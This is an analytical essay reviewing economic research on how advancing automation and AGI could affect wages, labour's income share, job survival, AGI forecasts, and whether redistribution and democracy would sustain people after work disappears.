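Wages may rise and then fall as automation advances. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the United States and eleven other industrial countries are all still in the rising phase, so more automation would raise average wages even as it lowered labour's share of income.

The average wage is the labour share times output per worker. Lowering the share cuts wages directly but may raise output by enough to make up for it. In a competitive economy where doubling both capital and labour doubles output, the wage-maximizing labour share provably depends only on capital per worker. In a worked example with 9 units of capital per worker, wages peak when labour receives about 66% of income. With 99 units, they peak at 55%.

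For the United States, Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) raises wages by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%. This is a more favourable view of recent decades than that of Acemoglu and Restrepo, who find that displacement has outpaced new tasks since 1987. The two are compatible if higher output made up for the weaker demand for labour.

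The size of the effect is less certain than the precise estimate suggests. The formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on the units used to measure capital. Measuring American capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, with the other estimates unchanged, would reverse the sign of the effect. Autor and Kausik also point out that their result assumes competition. If the labour share falls because a few companies have gained the power to charge more, wages fall with it.

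Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to small increases in automation from today's level. The paper's equation gives a wage of zero when the labour share is zero, so wages must start to fall at some point before then. The finding therefore supports the argument from history for the next stretch of automation, but not for the last.

### The race between automation and investment

The worked example held the supply of machines at 9. If the supply is 99 instead, and machines can do 90% of tasks, output is 55 and the wage is about 30, compared with a wage of 1 when there were 9 machines. The same level of automation can therefore go with very high or very low wages, depending on how much has been invested in machines. Workers gain as long as investment keeps ahead of automation, because every new machine makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable.

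More investment also makes the final fall larger. With 99 units of machines, the wage peaks at 30, then falls to 1 by the time machines can do 99% of tasks. A country that had invested heavily would see the highest wages in its history shortly before the largest fall.

Whether the fall ever comes depends on whether human tasks run out. Korinek and Suh consider the possibility that they never do, because there are always more complex tasks that machines can't yet do. Long-run wages then depend on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks, and faster automation is better for workers only up to a point. With the numbers from their simulations, their formulas imply that wages grow by 2% a year if the human share shrinks by 1% a year, and by 18%, the fastest rate possible, if it shrinks by 9%. If the share shrinks by 15% a year, wages grow by only 6% because investment can't keep up, and if it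 shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages collapse.

They simulate four scenarios. Two of them use timelines of 20 and 5 years, which come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of when AGI might arrive.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise nearly as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
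| AGI in 20 years | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Most disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

Output eventually grows by 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios, but this figure depends on assumptions about saving and the machines' productivity, so it illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. The burst scenario gives forecasters on both sides reason for caution. Wages collapse in its first years, but human labour regains value later, as investment catches up and the remaining human tasks become scarce again. Someone who looked only at the collapse would wrongly conclude that the loss was permanent.

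Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. The first adds an input that can't grow with investment, such as land or minerals. When this input receives a tenth of national income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for humans. This happens because the fixed input slows investment, so automation outpaces it. In the second extension, machines also do research. Better technology then makes both people and machines more productive, and wages can grow quickly even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are plausible but don't model them together.

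### Jobs reserved for people

A society could keep labour scarce by choosing to reserve some jobs for people even though machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call jobs like these, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, "nostalgic jobs".

In the worked example, suppose a country permanently reserves a tenth of all tasks for people. With 9 units of machines the wage is 1, so the policy achieves nothing. With 99 units the wage is 30, and with 999 it is about 86. But with 999 units, output is only about 93, compared with 1,000 under full automation. Adding more machines can never raise output or the wage above 100, because the reserved tasks limit what the rest of the economy can produce. Korinek and Suh find the same trade-off when they simulate a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth. Wages rise indefinitely, but the economy gives up a small part of its potential output at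 first and eventually almost all of it.

This cost makes the policy hard to sustain. Korinek and Suh add that leaving verdicts to people might become hard to defend if AI judges proved clearly fairer. A robot priest might also become good enough to pass for a human one.

The calculation assumes that reserved tasks are essential to everything else, so customers would have to spend more on them as they grew richer. If a household always spends a tenth of its income on human services, and its income rises from $50,000 to $500,000, that spending rises from $5,000 to $50,000, which could support much higher wages. But if the household wants only the same few haircuts and concerts as before, its spending hardly changes, and displaced workers looking for jobs in barbershops and concert halls push pay down. The excited camp's best argument, that rich customers will pay for human company and craft,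 depends on how much they will pay and how many people compete to provide it.

### Rising pay in disappearing jobs

Falling demand for labour can reduce the number of jobs without lowering pay for those who still have them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of core tasks that needs a person until machines can do all of them. If each job has ten core tasks scattered at random among all tasks, most jobs survive until late and then disappear quickly. When machines can do a share *F* of all tasks, the chance that a job still needs a person is 1 − *F*¹⁰, which is 65% when machines can do 90% of tasks, about 10% at 99% and 1% at 99.9%.

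In this model, total labour income near full automation shrinks in proportion to the tasks left to people and grows as AI tools and investment make the remaining human work more productive. Suppose machines go from doing 99% of tasks to 99.9%, while each remaining task becomes three times as valuable. People keep a tenth of their tasks, so total labour income falls by 70%. The number of jobs falls by about 90%, so the average remaining job pays about three times as much as before. If each remaining task became ten times as valuable instead, total labour income would stay the same.

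If we tracked only the pay of people with jobs, we would see wages rise rapidly throughout. George's travel agents show a mild version of this pattern. Since 2000, their average pay has almost caught up with that of other workers, but their number has halved, so their total pay, relative to the average wage, has fallen by about 43%. The rise in average pay therefore makes the occupation look healthier than it is, although many who left may have found other work.

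Edhan and Hellman also connect wages to investment, because workers save part of their pay and those savings help to finance machines. Rapid automation could therefore hold back further automation by cutting wages, until the owners of machines earn enough to finance it alone.

Their model is not based on data, and its results depend on how easily artificial workers can replace human ones. If owners of physical capital receive a third of income, adding artificial workers raises labour income as long as the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human workers is below 3. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) uses a different model and finds that AI raises wages unless this elasticity is well above the usual estimates. But those estimates come from partial automation, and an AGI able to do every human task would presumably be a much closer substitute for human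 workers.

### Wages at the cost of computing

In Edhan and Hellman's model, people contribute only through tasks that machines can't do, so labour income disappears when no such tasks are left. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less bleak conclusion because it lets people go on working alongside machines. It assumes that machines can eventually do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

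He distinguishes bottleneck tasks, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. Live performance and hospitality may be examples of supplementary work. Machines eventually take over all bottleneck tasks. If only people did some of them, the output of those tasks would stay fixed while the output of everything else expanded, and they would become so valuable that using computing for them would be worthwhile too. People may keep doing bottleneck tasks alongside machines or move into supplementary work that isn't worth automating.

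Workers' wages then settle at the value of the computing that their work saves. Suppose a machine needs 10 units of computing to do an hour of a nurse's work, and each unit could produce $4 worth of other goods. The nurse would earn $40 an hour. A hospital would use computing rather than pay her more, and if it paid her less, another employer would hire her away to free up computing. If engineers cut the requirement to 1 unit, her wage would fall to $4 an hour. For workers who can do several tasks, the wage depends on the task that needs the most computing.

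Supplementary work that stays human pays less than this limit, because machines would take it over if it paid more. Restrepo extends the argument to work where customers value a human touch, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI that knew them perfectly was available at any hour. He thinks enough computing power could make up for almost any preference for people. If some customers would refuse a machine at any price and quality, his limit on wages doesn't apply to the people they hire.

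Because each person's wage has a ceiling while computing keeps growing, labour's share of income falls toward zero. If machines have nine times the computing power of all human brains together, labour's share is at most 10%, and at 999 times it is at most 0.1%. The share may not get close to zero for a long time. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains.

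Wages can rise even when the labour share is near zero. In Restrepo's model, when machines also do research, technology improves as computing grows, and wages rise with technology. If computing grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, output would grow by about 30% a year and wages by 10%. At that rate, a wage that had fallen from 4.3 to 1 would take about fifteen years to recover.

### Higher wages and a collapse at the same time

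Restrepo writes that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it, while Korinek and Suh write that wages collapse. Their conclusions differ mostly because they measure from different starting points.

Restrepo proves that total wages can't be lower than before by imagining that a small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces things the old way. They could earn there what they earned before. If that were more than they earned in the AGI economy, their move would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its workers efficiently. In the proof, however, "before" means an economy with no computing at all, which corresponds to the first row of the worked example, where the wage is 1. The wage at full automation is also 1, so workers as a group are no worse off than when they had no machines, but they are much worse off than at the peak of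 4.3. Today's workers already use many machines, so the peak may be the more relevant comparison for them.

The guarantee also covers only the sum of all wages, so some people can lose a great deal while others gain. It assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, but a zone without AGI would have to outbid the AGI economy for farmland and energy. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, which helps workers who own land.

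The path to full automation also affects wages. If machines learn to do every task while computing is still scarce, employers automate gradually, and Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly to their final level. Similarly, in the worked example, if machines could do everything from the start and only their number grew, the wage would stay at 1. If computing is already plentiful and employers are waiting for the software, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers whose skills are still needed earn a large premium until machines can do the last of their tasks. Restrepo shows that the wage for a skill must drop at that moment.

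Knowing what is holding automation back can therefore help a forecaster judge the danger to wages. If employers could already automate a job but can't get enough chips, its pay has probably begun to reflect the cost of computing. If they have plenty of chips but lack a system that can do the last part of the job, high and rising pay may be a sign that a large fall is coming.

### Comparative advantage and the "lump of labour"

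None of these models assumes a fixed amount of work, which is the belief George accuses pessimists of holding. In the worked example, output grows tenfold, customers buy all of it, and everyone has a job at the going wage. Wages fall because machines can do whatever additional work customers want.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs are new combinations of old tasks, in answer to the usual objection that people will invent new tasks, as they have since 1940. For example, writing instructions for AI systems is a new occupation, but it consists of setting a goal, drafting a text, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. A machine that can do each of these can do the new job as soon as someone invents it. This argument is convincing for full automation but weaker for the years before, when people may be quicker than machines at learning new combinations.

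A better objection comes from Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. Likewise, even if an AI were better than people at everything, some of its uses would be more valuable than others, and people could do the less valuable work. *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?* (Gans 2025) puts this in terms of opportunity cost, which is what we give up by using something one way instead of another. Robots will do a task only if we give up less by using them for it than by using people. The paper also warns of a "lump of AI" fallacy in models that leave out what AI can actually do.

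The reasoning is sound as long as computing is scarce, and it explains why wages in Restrepo's model stay above zero, but not how far above. Suppose an accountant takes an hour over a tax return that a machine can do in two minutes. If an hour of the machine's time is worth $3,000 elsewhere, two minutes are worth $100, and the accountant can charge up to $100 an hour. If the machine's time is worth $60 an hour, the accountant still has a comparative advantage in tax returns but can charge at most $2 an hour.

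Restrepo argues that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage requires only one of two trading countries to specialize. People who rely on the theory often picture both specializing, with AI doing research, say, and people doing everything else. But when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country may make both goods, and its costs set the price that the tiny country receives. If AI is the huge country, people earn what it would cost AI to do the same work.

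Trade theory does imply that the tiny country will be no worse off than if it didn't trade at all. The argument has the same weakness as the one about Restrepo's zone without AGI, because people may no longer be able to get the land and other inputs they would need to manage alone. Wages could also be too low to live on. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after 1920, but the hauling was no longer worth their feed. If $2 an hour doesn't cover the accountant's food and rent, the accountant will need income from something other than work.

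## Will automation reach the last tasks?

The steepest falls in wages described above happen only when people run short of tasks that machines can't do. If some valuable tasks always need people, and investment keeps adding machines for them to work with, wages could keep rising as they have for most of the past two centuries. Full automation would then never arrive, and nobody would need to predict its effects from the historical record.

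### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists whom Tawil puts in the patient group, expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish inventing a method, such as the large language model, from building products with it and from using those products. A method can improve suddenly, but companies still have to test products, and employers still have to reorganize work around them.

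Delays are longest where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helps identify sepsis in old records but doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 systems that make predictions about individuals, such as their risk of committing a crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques.

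A technology can also be widely used but only for a small share of work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

These delays would postpone the effects of full automation but not prevent it, because full automation depends only on what machines can do. The second part of the argument, about how machines learn, is more relevant to whether they will reach that point. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades, partly because they had to learn on real roads. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra sums up the problem: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system learns. If many jobs are like driving, no laboratory can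 produce a machine that does everything, however good its methods are.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that automation changes which tasks are valuable. When machines do something cheaply, its price falls, and people move to work that machines can't yet do, including work that doesn't exist today. AGI, defined as a system that can do all economically valuable work, would therefore stay out of reach, because new valuable tasks would appear as machines learned the old ones. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI systems. This argument holds only if people learn the new tasks before machines do.

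### How far do human tasks hold back growth?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) try to measure the importance of the tasks that machines haven't taken over. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that output depends mostly on whichever tasks are scarcest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices (large tables of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

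To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that American industries have needed since 1950 and to estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. Across private business, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

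They then combined these estimates with official data on output, capital and labour. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Total factor productivity, the part of output that more machines and more workers can't explain, grew by 1.2% a year. If machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened.

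By this count, machines already do four fifths of the tasks, yet workers still received 58% of business income in 2023. This supports the case that automation's benefits will continue, because it suggests that people can earn most of an economy's income from a small share of its tasks, as long as those tasks are essential.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of all costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by [1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). They set σ at 0.3. Software accounts for 2% of costs, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy, making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. With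 a share of 15%, in the middle of Korinek's range for purely cognitive work, the gain would be about 7%.

These results depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, infinitely productive cognitive work would more than triple output. As evidence for a low value, Jones and Tonetti point out that a computer chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3%. Computing became so cheap that businesses spend a smaller share of their income on it despite using far more.

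In their simulations, people keep 3% of tasks forever, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. If machines continue to improve at their historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. In practice, something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would limit income.

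Workers' eventual share of income depends on whether automation reaches the last tasks. If people keep 3% of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because what machines make becomes almost free while human work stays scarce. Labour then receives nearly all income, although growth slows to the rate at which people themselves improve. If machines do everything, capital's share rises to 100%. Yet in the simulation based on historical patterns, growth follows almost the same path for about 75 years in both cases, so a forecaster with growth figures up to the 2090s couldn't tell which outcome was coming.

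Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and its numbers are fragile. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. The February abstract, posted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put a similar gap at 5 points or more in every industry studied, but the March version put it at 3 or more. The task lists also include only work that existed in 1950, so the method can't show how often new kinds of work have appeared.

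The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects faster growth because they think automation will come earlier. According to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Jones's fastest scenario as of July had growth reaching 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then.

### Work that customers want from a person

Jones and Tonetti suggest several tasks that people may keep for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night and playing professional sport. Rewiring is on the list because it is hard for machines, and engineers may solve that problem. Sport is different because the audience pays partly to watch a human, so sprinters would keep their jobs even if a robot could run 100 metres in five seconds.

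Demand of this kind could survive any improvement in machines, so it is the most durable reason to think that some human work will remain. How much will remain is less clear. Amodei doubts that there is enough to employ nearly everyone, though he is less sure of this than of his other claims. He notes that many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist, and that his sister preferred the bedside manner of Claude, his company's AI, when she had medical problems during a pregnancy. This is weak evidence, since someone who asks a cheap chatbot for help at midnight might still choose a person who was equally available and charged the same price.

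Even a large market for human companionship might not be a weak link, because much of that work would be supplementary in Restrepo's sense.

### AI as a general substitute for labour

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes the past much as George does. He accepts that displaced farmworkers found other jobs and that there is no fixed amount of work, but he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course.

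His most important reason is the breadth of what AI can do. Farmworkers displaced by tractors could move to factories because tractors couldn't do factory work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one could once have tried another. A technology that can do all three removes those alternatives at the same time. AI is also coming to match people's general abilities instead of their skill at one trade, so it will tend to be good at whatever new jobs appear.

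Earlier workers also benefited from doing the tasks that machines could not. Amodei argues that AI companies now deliberately close such gaps. They measure where a model fails, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them. For instance, early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers soon fixed this.

But anyone can spot the wrong number of fingers in a picture, whereas a bad hiring decision may take years to show, and a company can't quickly collect thousands of examples of one. Amodei most directly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, because they think the remaining weaknesses are increasingly the kind that are slow and expensive to fix.

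Amodei gives two further reasons, which concern the transition to full automation more than its eventual outcome. The first is that AI is improving faster than people can retrain. In two years, coding models went from barely finishing a line to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. The second is that AI seems to overtake weaker performers first in many occupations at once, which could leave people of lower ability with no other work to move into. He acknowledges that speed alone doesn't prevent employment from recovering later.

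Amodei replies that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time". He expects start-ups to help old companies adopt AI or to replace them with businesses that need fewer workers. He thinks physical work will protect workers only temporarily, because AI will help to design robots and then control them. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he benefits when people believe that AI is powerful, just as Andreessen Horowitz benefits when people don't fear it.

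He also accepts the idea behind weak links. According to Fortune (2026), he has cited Amdahl's law, the computing principle that a system can go only as fast as its slowest component. He and Jones therefore disagree more about how long human bottlenecks will last than about their effects.

The brain's limits provide a more general argument for an endpoint. Korinek and Suh's endless-task scenario requires a supply of ever more complex tasks that people can do and machines can't. But a brain has finite computing power, so there must be a limit to how complex a task people can do. If thinking is a form of computation, a machine with enough power and the right program could do all of these tasks. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers already have the computing power of between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so a lack of power doesn't explain why no machine can yet replace a good office manager.

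The argument shows that such a machine is possible, but not that anyone will find the right program, obtain the data to train it or run it for less than the manager's salary. It also doesn't apply to work that customers want a person to do, such as competitive sprinting, because more computing can't make a machine human.

The fate of displaced workers is less disputed than it seems. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that such systems would be better than people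 at moving to new tasks. So although Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI within a decade, they accept that if it did arrive that soon, new tasks wouldn't provide work for displaced people as they did in the past.

### Capability and adoption in 2026

The joint essay also predicted that AI might outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score under its standard conditions rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But both sides had allowed for such gains, so they do little to show which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the tasks easiest to score seldom define a profession. GPT-4 reportedly beat 90% of candidates on the American bar exam, but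 that was little evidence of whether it could practise law.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to work, called the "time horizon." This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's 2026 figures, the time horizon is about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, tested in March 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

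Recent estimates suggest that the horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in 14 months. But this projection extrapolates from a short record and has the same weakness as the optimists' extrapolation from wages. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is far below what most employers would accept without supervision. The tasks that METR can score may also not resemble the last ones that need people.

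In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's own research work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. Even if Claude did that quarter of the work instantly, research would speed up by only about a third unless people also became faster at the rest.

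Companies' demonstrations can be even harder to interpret. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents copied existing code. The newsletter still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with almost no help.

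Adoption has been much slower than these gains in ability. Census Bureau surveys found that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. These figures count a firm that uses AI for a few emails the same as one that has handed whole departments over to it, so they are weak evidence of how many tasks people have stopped doing.

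### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but a machine could pass those exams without being able to do anyone's job. The forecasts below use more demanding definitions.

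| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, three members (November 2025) | Strong AGI, able to do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
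| Narayanan and Kapoor (November 2025) | People still outperform the best AI in many jobs | For at least the next 50 years |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the experts' median estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80%. Combined with the median date of 2050, this implies roughly a 40% chance by that year. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

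Its definition leaves out mainly physical jobs, so meeting it wouldn't amount to full automation. Those jobs may be the hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Humans evolved over millions of years to walk, see and handle objects, but they did not evolve to play chess. The last tasks to be automated may therefore be largely nursing, repairs and cleaning, long after machines can do the work of lawyers and economists.

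The AI Futures Project expects faster change because it thinks each generation of AI will soon build a better one. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that this loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and continue until AI can do the things sceptics now consider out of reach. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of real-world data and experience would hold the loop back, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself in this way.

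Narayanan and Kapoor would regard strong AGI in use within a decade as proof that their view had failed, but they don't think a single product launch should change anyone's mind. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange, and in *AI as Normal Technology*'s guide to the essay they asked how reliable anyone's evidence could be if one release overturned it.

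When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project's three members were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, they had pushed these dates back by two to four years because of events and a revised model. The strongest evidence against their view would be AI taking over nearly all the work of AI research without progress speeding up much. A partial takeover would be harder to interpret. One reader of the joint essay asked about a world in which AI does 60 to 70% of research tasks while people still supply the important ideas. By the weak-link arithmetic, research would then go at most about three times as fast, which both sides could fit into their accounts.

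Failures at everyday tasks would do even less to settle the disagreement, because neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

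## Could people live better without wages?

Under full automation, nearly everyone would have to live on income that doesn't come from a job, such as pensions, savings and rent, as many retired people already do.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, argue confidently that most people would do very well without wages. The three run Mechanize, a company that works to automate labour, and they end the essay by saying they want this future "as soon as possible" and are hiring engineers. They accept that wages will probably collapse, perhaps below what it costs to stay alive, but they expect the economy to grow so much that income from investments, property and government payments will more than replace the lost wages.

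Barnett and colleagues' main historical example is child labour. In farming societies, children worked from as young as five because their families couldn't afford to let them play. Machines then raised output per hour of work, parents stopped needing their children's earnings, and countries built public schools and banned child labour. Barnett and colleagues think future laws may treat adult work the same way, as unnecessary or even inhumane.

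They also cite the growth of public social spending, which covers pensions, health care, housing and support for families, disabled people and the unemployed. In developed countries it rose from under 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35% in the twenty-first. As countries get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on the people who struggle most to work.

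They use Qatar to illustrate the result. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, but only citizens, the other 6%, are eligible for most government benefits, including a minimum pension worth more than $5,700 a month and retirement at 50. In their comparison, full automation would put machines in the migrants' place and humanity in the citizens'.

Finally, they call a tenfold increase in output "very conservative". They calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year on average. Paying roughly 270 million adults that much would cost about $40 trillion, which is more than the American economy produces today but only about 13% of an economy ten times as large.

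The country could therefore afford the payments, but tax revenue might not rise in proportion to output. The American government gets most of its money by taxing pay, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that taxes on labour could shrink just when people most need redistribution. Company taxes supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine (2025). Suppose output grows tenfold and profits rise from 40% of national income to all of it. Profits would then be 25 times as large, but company taxes at today's rates would bring in only about 2.9 times the government's present total revenue. Governments also tax spending and property, so this estimate is low. Still, payments on the scale that Barnett and colleagues describe would require a decision to tax the owners of machines much more heavily.

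### Why the rich began to share

Barnett and colleagues extrapolate from past sharing of wealth rather than from past wages. Social spending rose during a century in which employers needed workers, armies needed soldiers and governments needed taxpayers. That history fits "rich societies share their wealth" and "rulers share with the people they need" equally well. These rules predict different outcomes under full automation, when rulers might need hardly anyone.

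In the nineteenth century most Western countries gave the vote to many more people, and large programmes of redistribution followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. An elite facing an angry crowd can offer it money, but the crowd knows the payments may stop once it goes home. A promise of redistribution is more believable if poorer people get the vote, because they will then help to set future taxes.

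On this theory, the vote was valuable because it would outlast the threat that produced it. Voters might therefore maintain redistribution even after they could no longer stop factories by striking. But an elite keeps such a commitment only while breaking it would be worse for it than keeping it. Until now, a government that cancelled elections has had to worry about strikes, tax revolts and soldiers who refuse to fire.

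Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's account of industrialization, which made democracy less frightening to elites and refusing it more dangerous. A landlord had reason to fear that voters would divide up his estate, but a car factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains also gave ordinary people ways to hurt a government that ignored them. Garfinkel expects full automation to remove most of the danger of refusing democracy. If machines do the work, the fighting and the policing, people can no longer apply pressure by striking or resisting conscription, and protest becomes easier to suppress. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because a large population living on welfare payments might vote for radical redistribution.

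Garfinkel adds that states have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. If he had to bet, he would bet against its survival, though he thinks nobody can be confident. The long record supports this bet only weakly, because for nearly all of that time most people were poor farmers who couldn't read. A forecaster who counted only rich countries with educated populations would be much more hopeful. Garfinkel's argument from the causes of democracy is stronger, but he warns that theories of democratization are very hard to confirm.

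Other causes may have mattered more than fear of revolt. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research and finds three main explanations for the rise of democracy: economic growth that reduced inequality, governments' need for large civilian armies, and the growing value of educated workers. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially democratic. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, since crowds and strikers can threaten a government without many guns. The military explanation has better support. Most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes.

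Full automation would weaken all of these causes, so their relative importance matters less for forecasting its effects. Machines would replace the soldiers and the educated workers, and inequality would probably rise.

Von Knebel explains that owners who can easily move their wealth abroad have less reason to fear voters, because a government that taxes them too heavily will lose the tax base. Automation could strengthen this effect, since data centres and robot factories may be easier to relocate than businesses that depend on skilled local workers. Elites might then tolerate elections indefinitely, but only because voters couldn't take much from them, and democracy would do little for the living standards of people who own nothing.

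### People who already live without working

Rich democracies spend large sums on pensioners, who don't work and can't go on strike. This is a counterexample to the idea that governments share only with those they need.

But pensioners vote, and so do their working children, who would otherwise have to support them. Most workers also expect to grow old, so a vote for generous pensions is partly a vote for their own future income. Under full automation, there would be no working majority to vote alongside pensioners or pay contributions from wages. Pensions show that votes can protect non-working people for decades, at least in a society where most voters work.

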